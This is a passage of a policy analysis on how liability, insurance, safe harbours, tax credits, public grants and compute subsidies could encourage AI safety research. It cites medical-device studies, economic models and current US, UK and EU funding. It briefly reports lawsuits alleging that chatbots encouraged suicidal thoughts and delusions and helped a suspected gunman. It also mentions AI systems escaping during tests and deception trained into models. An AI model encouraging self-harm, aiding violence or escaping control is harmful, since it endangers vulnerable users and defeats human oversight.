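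The opposite happened with radiation scanners. In late 2009 the press reported that hospitals had exposed patients to far too much radiation in CT scans. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, used the same before-and-after method and found that the scare led to new technologies for reducing the risk. The published version of the study adds that firms also brought out more new products. According to OncLive, manufacturers promised safeguards including an alert when a dose is likely to exceed the recommended level and a maximum dose that hospitals can set.

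The scanner study is weaker evidence about liability, because the law did not change. Patients, hospitals and regulators became more worried at the same time, and Galasso and Luo (2020) show in *Online Appendices* that the Food and Drug Administration also took longer to approve these devices. Lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but the study cannot isolate their effect.

Two further studies examine the effect of lawsuits more directly. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo) found that leading device makers introduced fewer new products in categories that attracted lawsuits, even if they were not the ones sued, but did not slow their patenting. Litigation also appeared to lead firms to develop safer devices. *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti, 2016) reports that device patents fell by 14% in states that limited liability for medical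 malpractice, with a particularly clear effect in surgery and orthopaedics, where malpractice claims are frequent. A Cato Institute brief on that research suggests that doctors who fear being sued buy safer equipment, and inventors respond to the demand.

The results differ mainly because a scanner manufacturer could redesign its machines, knew roughly how to lower the dose, and had a valuable market to protect, while DuPont could not redesign the implant and lost almost nothing by leaving. A developer that sells access to its own chatbot resembles the scanner manufacturer. One that publishes a model for anyone to download is more like DuPont, since it earns little from each user and cannot control what they do with the model. Strict liability might lead it to stop publishing models rather than investigate their risks. The amount of liability also matters, as Viscusi and Moore's figures suggest,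 because at some point leaving a market costs less than making the product safe.

All of these industries faced dangers that had already occurred, so the studies are much stronger evidence for using liability to encourage research on present-day harms than on catastrophic risk.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Families and state governments are suing chatbot companies over suicides, delusions and violence. In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, Moen (2026) reviewed the court records and found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. Families were still pursuing their cases in San Francisco on 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

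| Suits | Main allegations | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies, filed October 2024 | Defects in a companion-chatbot app caused the death of a 14-year-old boy | A judge let most claims proceed in May 2025; the parties settled, and the case ended in October 2026 |
| Twelve coordinated cases against OpenAI in San Francisco | ChatGPT encouraged delusions and suicidal thoughts, and OpenAI launched it without adequate safety testing | No finding of liability |
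| Three federal suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University | OpenAI shares responsibility for the attack because ChatGPT helped the suspected gunman | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them in October 2026 |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI, and separate suits by eight other states | OpenAI misled consumers about safety and endangered children | No ruling by late October 2026 |

The judge in the Garcia case ruled before any trial, so she did not decide whether the allegations were true. She treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. If other courts follow her, families can sue over weak safeguards under product liability law.

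OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Winning that point would not end the chatbot cases, but it would push them towards negligence, which gives OpenAI less reason to improve on what other companies do. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) note that a California court ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue, and that a jury found Instagram and YouTube negligent in March 2026. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the question by treating AI systems as products under federal law.

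Companies introduced many safeguards after the first suits. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in autumn 2025 (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that OpenAI points to parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections. Most of these safeguards use methods that already existed, and banning teenagers removes the danger without anyone learning how to make the chatbot safe for them.

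Some of the work was research. In August 2025, when the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That October, it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. It also reported that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in several kinds of mental health conversation. It later offered up to $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health. Character.AI said it would fund a non-profit safety laboratory.

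The suits may have prompted some of this, but the timing does not prove it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had published research on emotional dependence on ChatGPT in March 2025, five months before the Raine suit. California passed a law on companion chatbots in autumn 2025. In December, 42 state attorneys general demanded more rigorous testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Bad publicity could have had the same effect. Comparing companies that were sued early with similar ones that were not would help, but all the large companies were watching the same cases.

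The eight states' suits also address more than present-day harms. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they seek limits on developing models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure the models are aligned with human values. Such an order would create strong demand for alignment research, but a judge may well doubt that harm to teenagers justifies it.

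The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will give European families a clearer route to compensation for harm from products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and medically recognised psychological harm as an injury. A victim need not prove negligence, and a court may presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But a company can still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has removed that defence. Because the test is the state of scientific knowledge rather than what the company knew, a company gains nothing by ignoring published research but has less reason to go beyond it. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped people who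 sue for negligence.

### Bankruptcy, causation and incriminating research

Character.AI illustrates the problem of a company that cannot pay. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 while losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and hoped to resolve all the legal claims against it through the bankruptcy. High computing and staff costs contributed to the losses, as well as the lawsuits. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that in December the company announced it would sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash and a technology licence to Disney for $20 million. State attorneys general oppose the deals and asked for a delay.

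Suppose that a company worth $44.7 million, the total of those two sales, ran a 1% risk of doing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm would be $100 million, but the owners' expected loss would be at most $447,000. With so little at stake, no rule about who pays can create much incentive for safety research. One remedy is for victims to sue a richer partner as well. Garcia also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders, and Google joined the settlement. However, the implant study suggests that investors and suppliers who fear such claims may avoid risky start-ups altogether. Another remedy is to require insurance.

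Harm can also be hard to trace to an AI system. A person who dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot may have had other serious troubles, and the family has to show that the chatbot caused the death. A terrorist might combine answers from several models with published papers. According to *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*, California's AB 316 stops anyone who develops, modifies or uses an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove causation. Stored conversations make chatbot cases easier to trace than many others, and a law could require companies to keep such records for AI agents too.

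Research can increase a company's liability. *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that Florida alleges OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings. Florida could not make this allegation if nobody at the company had looked for the dangers. A study still pays for itself if it finds a problem that is cheap to fix, but if nobody can solve the problem and the company keeps selling the product, the study may become evidence of recklessness in what would otherwise be an ordinary injury claim. Much research on catastrophic risk is of this second type, so liability may discourage it where it is most needed.

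Strict liability weakens this effect, because ignorance does not excuse the company from paying compensation. The punitive damages Weil proposes would not require recklessness either. A more direct solution is to keep some findings out of court. American courts already refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as proof that the original design was defective. Since 2005, federal law has also let hospitals report errors confidentially to patient safety organisations, without giving victims' lawyers access to the reports. A similar rule for AI could protect studies that a company promptly shares with a regulator. The rule would deprive some victims of their best evidence, so the protection should probably lapse if the company fails to act on what it found.

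### When developers are too optimistic

Full liability can fail even if every company can pay and every harm is traceable. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that first decides how many people may use a new system and later decides whether to release it widely or withdraw it. The developer is more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm to others. If the law charges it for all the damage that actually occurs, its expected gain from release exceeds society's by

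(N + 1)·(Eₛ − E_d)·μ

Here N is the number of households, μ is the number of users, and Eₛ and E_d are the harm to each household that society and the developer, respectively, expect from each additional user. The 1 represents the developer, who suffers the harm like everyone else. If society and the developer expect the same harm, the gap disappears and liability works perfectly.

Suppose the system would earn $60 million, and society expects it to cause $100 million of harm while the developer expects $20 million. The developer accepts full liability and releases the system because it expects to come out $40 million ahead, but society expects a net loss of $40 million. A developer that expected no harm would release the system no matter what liability the law imposed, and would see no point in research to prevent the harm.

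A charge before release, based on the harm that the regulator expects, does better. But Guerreiro and colleagues find that the ideal charge also depends on what the developer believes, and developers could lower their bill by pretending to be pessimistic. They therefore recommend a mandatory limited test followed by approval or withdrawal. When the risk is high enough to justify a test, the best number of test users is

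κ·(α·Λ·N/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

up to a maximum of κ, the number at which the test is certain to reveal the danger. Λ compares the value of learning with the cost of exposing one more person, and α measures how much information improves as the test grows. If α is 0.5 and the developer's Λ is twice society's, the developer would test the system on four times as many people as it should.

In this model, the developer can use what it learns from the test only to decide on release, not to make the system safer. The model also assumes that withdrawal ends the harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for a system that could escape during the test or help someone make a weapon. The result also favours society's beliefs over the developer's by definition, so if the developer is right about the risk, the regulator will block a useful product. Still, the model explains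 why liability alone is least reliable for catastrophic risk, where opinions differ most.

### Insurance

Compulsory insurance could reduce the problem of optimism, because the price depends on what the insurer believes. An insurer that covers a loss L with probability q charges about

(1 + g)·q·L

where g covers its costs and profit. Suppose that L is $500 million, q is 2% and g is 30%. The annual premium is $13 million. A research project that costs $5 million and convinces the insurer that the probability has halved saves the developer $6.5 million in its first year. A developer that put the probability at 0.2% would expect the same project to save only $500,000 in damages, and without insurance would not fund it. It would not buy the insurance voluntarily either, since it would be paying $13 million for cover that it considered worth $1 million.

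Weil's current framework includes insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). Developers would then save money by showing that a model lacks such capabilities, which gives them a reason to invent good tests but also to look for lenient ones. The insurer has a reason to distinguish good tests from lenient ones because it pays if the test is wrong.

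Insurers have paid for safety research in other fields. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which in 2012 introduced a crash test in which only the outer edge of a car's front hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 luxury cars tested earned one of the top two ratings, and manufacturers redesigned their cars to do better. Car insurers receive enough claims each year to see which designs save money. Insurers have few claims records for AI and none for AI catastrophes. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general business policies, which suggests that many would rather avoid the risk than study it.

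Nuclear power offers a partial answer for rare disasters. American reactor operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance per site, and after a larger accident at any plant they would all contribute to a fund that brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Every operator therefore has a financial stake in its competitors' safety. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to share safety research, which ordinary liability does not. But the law caps the nuclear industry's liability at that total, so operators have no financial reason to prevent damage above it. The $16 billion is also less than 0.2% of the damage in the kind of $10 trillion catastrophe Weil describes.

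### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would shield developers from many lawsuits over errors made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems. In return, developers would publish and update documents describing how a model works, what it was tested on and how they intend it to behave. The shield would not cover recklessness or fraud. An early version of California's SB 813 instead offered developers protection against injury claims if a private body had certified them.

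Such a deal can destroy the incentive that liability creates. Suppose a developer expects to pay $40 million in damages and can avoid them by publishing documents that cost $1 million to produce. It gains $39 million and no longer has a financial reason to prevent the accidents. In the spending model, its share of the harm falls to zero, and so does its research. A safe harbour based on certification is better only if the certifier demands evidence that existing methods cannot supply. Otherwise it works like a negligence rule, and the developer stops spending on safety research once it has met the standard.

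Texas has had a narrower version since January 2026. A company has a defence against penalties under the state's AI law if it discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming. This reduces companies' fear that their research will be used against them, although it does not protect them from victims' lawsuits for damages under other laws. Legislators could combine this approach with Weil's formula. A developer would always compensate the people it injured, but it could reduce the punitive charge by proving that its research had lowered the risk of catastrophe. In the example with 100 cases, convincing evidence that the risk had halved would cut the charge from $10 million to $5 million per case, while weak evidence would not reduce it.

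## Tax credits, public funding and purchasing conditions

Testing duties, spending floors and liability all make developers pay for safety research. A government can instead pay for the research and attach conditions to the money. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel think this suits a country that sees AI as a race with China, because a tax incentive can reward safety research without penalising work on capabilities. Under their plan, developers would get a tax credit for safety research, and customers would get one for buying safe AI products. Developers whose systems proved unsafe would repay their tax benefits, and that money would fund public safety work.

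### A credit for safety research

American tax law already subsidises research. Companies can deduct the cost of domestic research immediately, a rule Congress has made permanent, according to its Joint Economic Committee. Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies* also describes a credit of up to 20% of research spending above a base amount, or 14% under a simpler method. These benefits apply equally to safety and capability research, so they don't shift spending from one to the other.

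In 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a special 25% tax credit in its *AI Security Tax Incentive*. The credit would cover eight research areas, including alignment, bias, data privacy and collaboration between people and AI, so a developer could claim it in full without doing any work on catastrophic risk. There are three main conditions: a developer must spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before, publish the findings (with redactions for security) and maintain a public safety framework. The credit would expire after ten years, to prompt a review. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that ARI was lobbying Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package, which Congress passed in July without it.

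The proposal leaves the size of the benefit unclear. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of a developer with $40 million of qualifying research and calculates 25% of that as $10 million, but then describes the $10 million as income on which the developer would pay no tax. At the American corporate tax rate of 21%, that exemption would save the developer $2.1 million, or about 5% of the cost of the research, whereas a tax credit would save it the full $10 million.

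The baseline rule matters just as much. In a hypothetical example, a developer spent $30 million on safety research last year and would spend $34 million this year without a credit, because its whole budget is growing. With a true 25% credit it would spend $40 million, so the credit adds $6 million of research. The table assumes that the developer responds only to the price of its next dollar of research this year.

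| What the credit covers | Cost to the treasury | Additional research | Additional research per $1 of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spending, no baseline | $10 million | $6 million | $0.60 |
| All spending, if it exceeds last year's | $10 million | $6 million | $0.60 |
| Only spending above last year's $30 million | $2.5 million | $6 million | $2.40 |
| Only spending above the $34 million already planned | $1.5 million | $6 million | $4.00 |

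Haykel's example applies the 25% rate to all of the developer's research, which suggests that ARI's baseline is a threshold for eligibility. If so, it saves the government no money on a growing company, which would pass it anyway. It could stop a company from making a small cut. A developer that had planned to reduce its spending from $30 million to $29 million would collect about $7.5 million for adding back slightly more than $1 million. That is a lot to pay for the extra research, and it gives the developer a strong incentive to make up the difference by relabelling other work. China gave large tax cuts to firms whose research spending passed a threshold, and Chen and colleagues estimated in 2021 that relabelling accounted for about 24% of the research those firms reported.

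Paying only for growth in research spending is cheaper, but it can weaken the incentive if the baseline resets every year. With a 25% credit, an extra dollar of research earns the developer 25 cents now but raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which cuts next year's credit by 25 cents. At an interest rate of 10%, the developer gains only 2.3 cents. The first American research credit, in 1981, had a similar flaw because its baseline was the firm's average spending over the previous three years. Congress changed the formula in 1989.

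A better baseline for AI might be a fixed percentage of each developer's current research budget, so that raising safety spending one year would not reduce the credit the next. With a 3% baseline and a 25% credit, a developer that added $100 million of capability research would lose $750,000 of credit unless it also spent more on safety research.

### What happened with orphan drugs

Supporters of a safety credit often cite the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. Drug companies had neglected rare diseases because too few patients would buy the treatments. The Act gave companies a 50% tax credit for clinical trial costs, seven years of exclusive rights to sell an approved drug for the disease, research grants, and advice from the Food and Drug Administration. Congress cut the credit to 25% starting in 2018.

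Companies brought roughly ten drugs for rare diseases to market in the decade before the Orphan Drug Act. Fermaglich and Miller counted 882 orphan designations that led to at least one approval in the 40 years after the Act, covering 392 diseases. Arbel argues that the Act's tax credit worked even though drug companies already had plenty of money, because it changed where they spent additional money.

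The number of approvals does not show how much the credit contributed, because the exclusive rights began at the same time and let companies charge very high prices, and biotechnology also improved enormously. A 2015 Ernst & Young study estimated that companies would have developed a third fewer orphan drugs without the credit, but a biotechnology trade group and a patients' organisation had commissioned it to defend the credit in Congress. Wesley Yin's 2008 study of clinical trials is more independent, though it measures the effect of the whole Act rather than the credit alone. It found a sustained increase in new trials for the more common of the rare diseases, but only a limited response for the rarest. That result is discouraging for exploratory safety research, which, like drugs for the rarest diseases, has few or no paying customers.

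Companies also took advantage of the definition of a rare disease, which is usually one that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. Some sought orphan status for a small subgroup of patients with a common disease. In 2017 Kaiser Health News found that more than 70 orphan drugs were first approved for the mass market, including the cholesterol drug Crestor. In March 2020 Gilead obtained orphan status for remdesivir as a treatment for Covid-19, because fewer than 200,000 Americans had been diagnosed by then. It gave up the status within days, after public criticism.

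An AI safety credit would be easier to exploit than the orphan drug credit. The orphan drug rules at least rely on a patient count, and the FDA decides whether each drug works before a company can sell it. Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed a 2025 draft of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's article, notes that AI safety has no comparably clear endpoint. In the draft, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose starting with broad categories that an auditor can verify, such as interpretability and resistance to attack, and refining them later. Waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research in the meantime.

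The proposals also leave out the exclusive rights that the Act offered, which let drug companies profit from their discoveries. ARI would instead require developers to publish theirs. A developer that expects to lose more from rivals copying its work than it gains from the credit won't claim it. Arbel suggests letting developers patent safety methods and requiring them to license the patents to everyone at modest rates. The fees would pay inventors when others use their methods, but many useful methods are hard to patent, and it's hard to detect a rival using one in its own training process.

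### Credits for buyers and repayment by unsafe developers

A credit for buyers could influence developers far more than a research credit. Arbel gives the example of a 10% tax credit on each token (the word fragments AI companies charge for) from a certified system. If a developer sold $10 billion of certified AI services a year to American customers, those customers would save $1 billion. By comparison, a 25% credit on $300 million of safety research would be worth $75 million. Foreign developers who wanted American customers would also have a reason to seek certification, as foreign appliance makers did when the United States subsidised efficient products.

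But if every leading model obtained a certificate, none would have a price advantage, and the treasury would be subsidising AI use in general. Appliance rebates suggest how much of that money could be wasted. Houde and Aldy found that about 70% of people who claimed American rebates for efficient appliances would have bought the same appliances anyway, and another 15% to 20% had only shifted their purchase by a few weeks. This would matter less for AI if developers improved their models to qualify, since the credit is meant to change the models as well as which ones people buy.

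The scheme therefore depends on the certificate. Arbel wants it to cover resistance to manipulation by users, signs of deception, and safeguards against misuse, starting with common-sense requirements that are updated once or twice a year. These updates would create demand for research, as tightening car exhaust limits did. A lax certifier would ruin the scheme. In 2010 American government investigators submitted 20 fake products for the Energy Star efficiency label and obtained it for 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. The programme then began to require independent laboratory tests, but no laboratory can yet test a model reliably for deception.

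Some other tax credits must already be repaid after a failure, which tax lawyers call recapture. Companies that claim the American credit for building chip factories must repay it if they significantly expand advanced chipmaking in China within ten years. Officials would find it much harder to establish whether an AI developer was responsible for a safety failure, as the chatbot lawsuits show, than to check whether a factory exists.

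The threat of repayment would also be small. A developer that had received $75 million a year for four years would have $300 million to lose, but if it put the chance of a failure at 1%, its expected loss would be $3 million. A developer that had never claimed the credit would have nothing to repay, so the clause would not affect companies that did no safety research. To address this, the 2025 draft added tax surcharges for developers that caused foreseeable harm, whether or not they had claimed a credit. Surcharges would cover those companies but give up much of the political advantage of an approach built on rewards.

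### Public research budgets

A grant can cover the whole cost of research that no company has a commercial reason to do, and a university can receive one without having a product to sell. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project makes grants of this kind. In February 2026 it awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund has about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If the first round uses all the money, the average grant will be roughly £450,000. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that researchers also get computing power and mentoring from the institute's scientists.

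The table compares public budgets with Epoch AI's estimate of what one developer spent on computing power for research in 2024. It converts pounds at about $1.34.

| Budget | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | $10 million in fiscal 2026; about $15 million with a loan | Current |
| CAISI under the House AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year | Passed committee |
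| CAISI under the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act | $100 million a year for three years | Not law |
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million ($36 million) in total | First grants awarded |
| Additional money for the UK AI Security Institute | £120 million ($161 million) | Announced in October 2026 |
| OpenAI's computing power for research and development | About $5 billion in 2024 | Estimate |

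Even with its loan, CAISI has about 0.3% of what OpenAI spent on computing power alone. Much of that money pays for testing models and writing voluntary standards, not all of which is research. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The American government does have money for AI. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion to promote the use of AI in science, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026).

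The proposal for $100 million a year comes from a draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte later offered the same figure as an amendment to the AI Security and Innovation Act but withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer gives another reason, which is that House rules prevented the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling. Obernolte told Saxena that the bills could reach the House floor in December as part of a larger package.

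Passing the $100 million proposal would not guarantee CAISI the money, because Congress first authorises a programme and then decides separately each year what to spend on it. For fiscal 2026 it allowed "up to" $10 million for CAISI, out of at least $55 million for AI research at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (Federal Budget IQ, *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*). The House bill for fiscal 2027 would cut the parent agency's research budget by $119 million, to $725 million (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science and Related Agencies Summary*). A stopgap law keeps agencies at current funding levels until 11 December (ExecutiveGov, *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*). A larger budget might also fund less research than its size suggests, because CAISI has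 to compete for experts with AI companies that pay much more.

Britain is increasing its spending, but not all of the money is for safety research. The package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes £165 million for biosecurity. A new laboratory will receive £100 million, and £65 million will go to tracking dangerous pathogens and developing treatments, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Those treatments could save lives after an AI-assisted attack, but they would not make the AI systems safer. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million to the laboratory in computing power, model access and technical help rather than cash. This may cost them much less than £200 million, and the laboratory will depend on companies whose models are part of the risk it studies.

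California plans to offer computing power instead of money. SB 53 set up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for safe, ethical and equitable AI, and to report by January 2027. CalCompute is still a plan, and the law makes it conditional on funding from the legislature. It could help university researchers who cannot afford to run large models, but they would still need developers' permission to study unreleased ones.

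### Levies and penalties that pay for research

A government can also raise research money through a levy on the industry. Britain has had one for gambling since April 2025. Licensed gambling companies pay up to 1.1% of their gross takings, and a fifth of the proceeds goes to research on gambling and its harms. The levy replaced voluntary donations, which had let companies choose how much to give and to whom. A 1% levy on OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 would have raised more than three times CAISI's current funds.

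Penalties can also fund research. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP and Transocean settled criminal charges in agreements that gave the US National Academy of Sciences $500 million for a 30-year programme on offshore drilling safety, human health and the environment. The Academy is independent of the companies and the government, and the 30-year term protects the programme from annual budget disputes.

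In a 2025 draft, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel similarly propose spending AI tax penalties on independent research and better benchmarks. Penalties are an unreliable source of funding, however. Deepwater Horizon led to a large research fund only because 11 workers had died and millions of barrels of oil had escaped. If AI companies obeyed the law, the fund would receive nothing, and under SB 53 it would take ten violations at the maximum penalty to raise $10 million. A levy raises money before anything goes wrong, though legislators can still cancel out the benefit by cutting other research funding.

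A new tax on AI companies would not necessarily fund safety research. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill based on a proposal for a tax that AI companies would pay in shares. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* describes its purpose as giving the public a voice inside the companies and raising revenue.

### Conditions on grants, prizes and contracts

Some of the conditions governments already attach to research funding would suit safety research. Since the end of 2025, US federal agencies have had to make the research papers they fund free to read on publication. The US defence research agency DARPA set a stronger condition in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025 and awarded $4 million to the winning team. Finalists had to release the systems they built, which find and repair software flaws automatically, for anyone to use.

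A prize pays for results, so nobody can win it by relabelling old spending, but the organiser must be able to measure success. DARPA could plant flaws in software and count how many each system repaired, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether a model would resist human control. A prize for research on catastrophic risk would need a narrower target, such as detecting deception that the organisers had trained into a model. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would create prize competitions, though mainly to speed up the use of AI.

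Purchasing conditions can influence companies that don't want a grant. American agencies generally may use a commercial cloud service only if it has passed a security assessment under the FedRAMP programme. Since 2025, White House rules have also required agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in decisions about medical care or public benefits, before using it, and to stop using systems that do not meet minimum standards. These rules mostly address present-day harms, and suppliers can usually satisfy them with existing methods.

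Government purchasing can change a whole market. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard, and manufacturers soon offered compliant computers to all customers. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" along these lines, which would give companies that lead on safety priority for government contracts, faster security clearances and government data for safety research.

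The value of a contract limits what a government can demand, because a company would refuse any condition that cost more than the contract was worth to it. In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If each agreement had required the company to spend 5% of the contract's value on published safety research, the four companies would have spent at most $40 million in total. That is more than twice CAISI's budget, but too little to change a frontier developer's priorities.

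### When cheaper computing power makes AI less safe

Public computing power can backfire if recipients may use it for anything. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies racing to build a powerful system. Each company buys computing power and divides it between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s. Better performance relative to rivals raises the chance of winning the race, and a disaster hurts everyone. Performance p and safety s follow

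p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that a company avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of safety. A and B measure how productive the company's safety and performance work is, respectively, and α and β measure how quickly the results of each grow with computing power. The important term is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as systems grow more capable. A 1% rise in performance lowers s by about θ%.

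Suppose that computing power becomes cheaper and a company doubles its use of it for both purposes. Putting the first equation into the second shows that s is multiplied by

2^(α − θβ)

This is greater than 1 only if θ is less than α/β. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold in a race between identical companies, where cheaper computing power makes disaster less likely when θ is below α/β and more likely when it is above. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. For a company that starts with a 90% chance of safety, doubling both inputs then raises the chance to 91.5% when θ is 0.5 but lowers it to 88.3% when θ is 1.5. Nobody has measured θ for the most capable systems, so a government offering cheap chips to all developers would not know whether it was making disaster more or less likely.

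In the model, the effect of subsidising one company depends on the size of the subsidy. A large enough subsidy brings the probability of disaster close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company can concentrate on safety. A modest subsidy can make disaster more likely, because rivals cut corners to catch up. For the same reason, helping a company that is only somewhat more careful than its competitors often raises the overall risk. Helping the careful company is the better choice if its rival believes that safety is trivially easy, provided that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

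Jensen and colleagues reached these conclusions by solving many numerical examples, so they have not proved that the conclusions hold in general. The model also treats the prize for winning as fixed, whereas real companies earn more from a better system even without rivals. It leaves out any harm from concentrating power in one company, and that harm would be a serious objection to a subsidy large enough to end the race.

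Jensen's *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* concludes that changing prices alone is not especially promising and that discounts for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. A government could also restrict subsidised computing power to safety experiments, which would lower the price of safety research without lowering the price of capability research. But a developer could run the safety experiments it had already planned on the subsidised machines and use its own chips for capability research. CalCompute could largely avoid this problem by serving university researchers, who are not competing to build the most powerful model.

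### Rich recipients and political favour

A tax credit for frontier developers would give public money to some of the world's richest companies. Arbel replies that the purpose is to change how they allocate their staff and chips, not to relieve a shortage of money. This is a good answer to the complaint that they don't need help, since even rich companies respond to prices, but it doesn't make the credit the best use of the money. A 25% credit on $300 million of safety research would cost $75 million, enough for about 120 grants of the average size in Britain's Alignment Project. Most of the credit would reward work already planned, unless the law had a strict baseline. Grants may also pay for work that would have happened anyway, but university researchers can choose questions with no commercial value. Companies have better access to their own models, so a government might reasonably fund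 both grants and a tax credit.

An ordinary tax credit also gives no immediate benefit to a company with no taxable profit, however large its research budget. Haykel suggests that such companies could receive the credit as cash or sell it. Either option would make the incentive work, but legislators may find it hard to defend paying cash to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Public funding also depends on who is in power. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Government purchasing depends on who is in power just as much. Early in 2026 the Defense Department used its buying power against Anthropic's safety conditions. It demanded that the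 company allow any lawful use of its models, and moved to exclude it from defence work when it would not drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

The House bill would write CAISI into law, which would make it harder to abolish but would not guarantee its budget or independence. A tax credit is better protected because any company that meets the conditions can claim it, whether or not officials like the company. Officials would still influence the credit by defining qualifying research, which ARI would leave largely to the Treasury. An endowment like the one created after Deepwater Horizon offers the most protection because the government no longer holds the money, but it would also be the hardest to redirect if the research turned out to be useless.

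## When rules on applications reduce safety work by model developers

A rule can increase safety work at one company and reduce it at another. Many rules on present-day harms bind deployers, such as a bank that uses a model to screen loan applications or a hospital that runs a chatbot for patients. There is good reason for this, because deployers know who will use the system and what could go wrong, but they may not know how the developer trained the model or where it tends to fail. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that no single company in the supply chain has a complete picture of the system.

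Steven Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law implies that a company that could help prevent a harm will do too little if it bears none of the cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example in which the human supervisor who approves an AI agent's last step is exposed to liability, but the designer of the faulty memory system that misled the agent is not. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) goes further and concludes that a rule on the deployer alone can make the finished product less safe than it would be with no rule.

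### How a weak rule lowers safety

In the simplest version of their model, a developer first brings a technology to safety level β0. A deployer then raises it to β1 and sells the product, which earns rβ1 because customers pay more for safety. The developer receives a share δ of this revenue and the deployer receives the rest. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds:

developer's profit = δrβ1 − c0β0²

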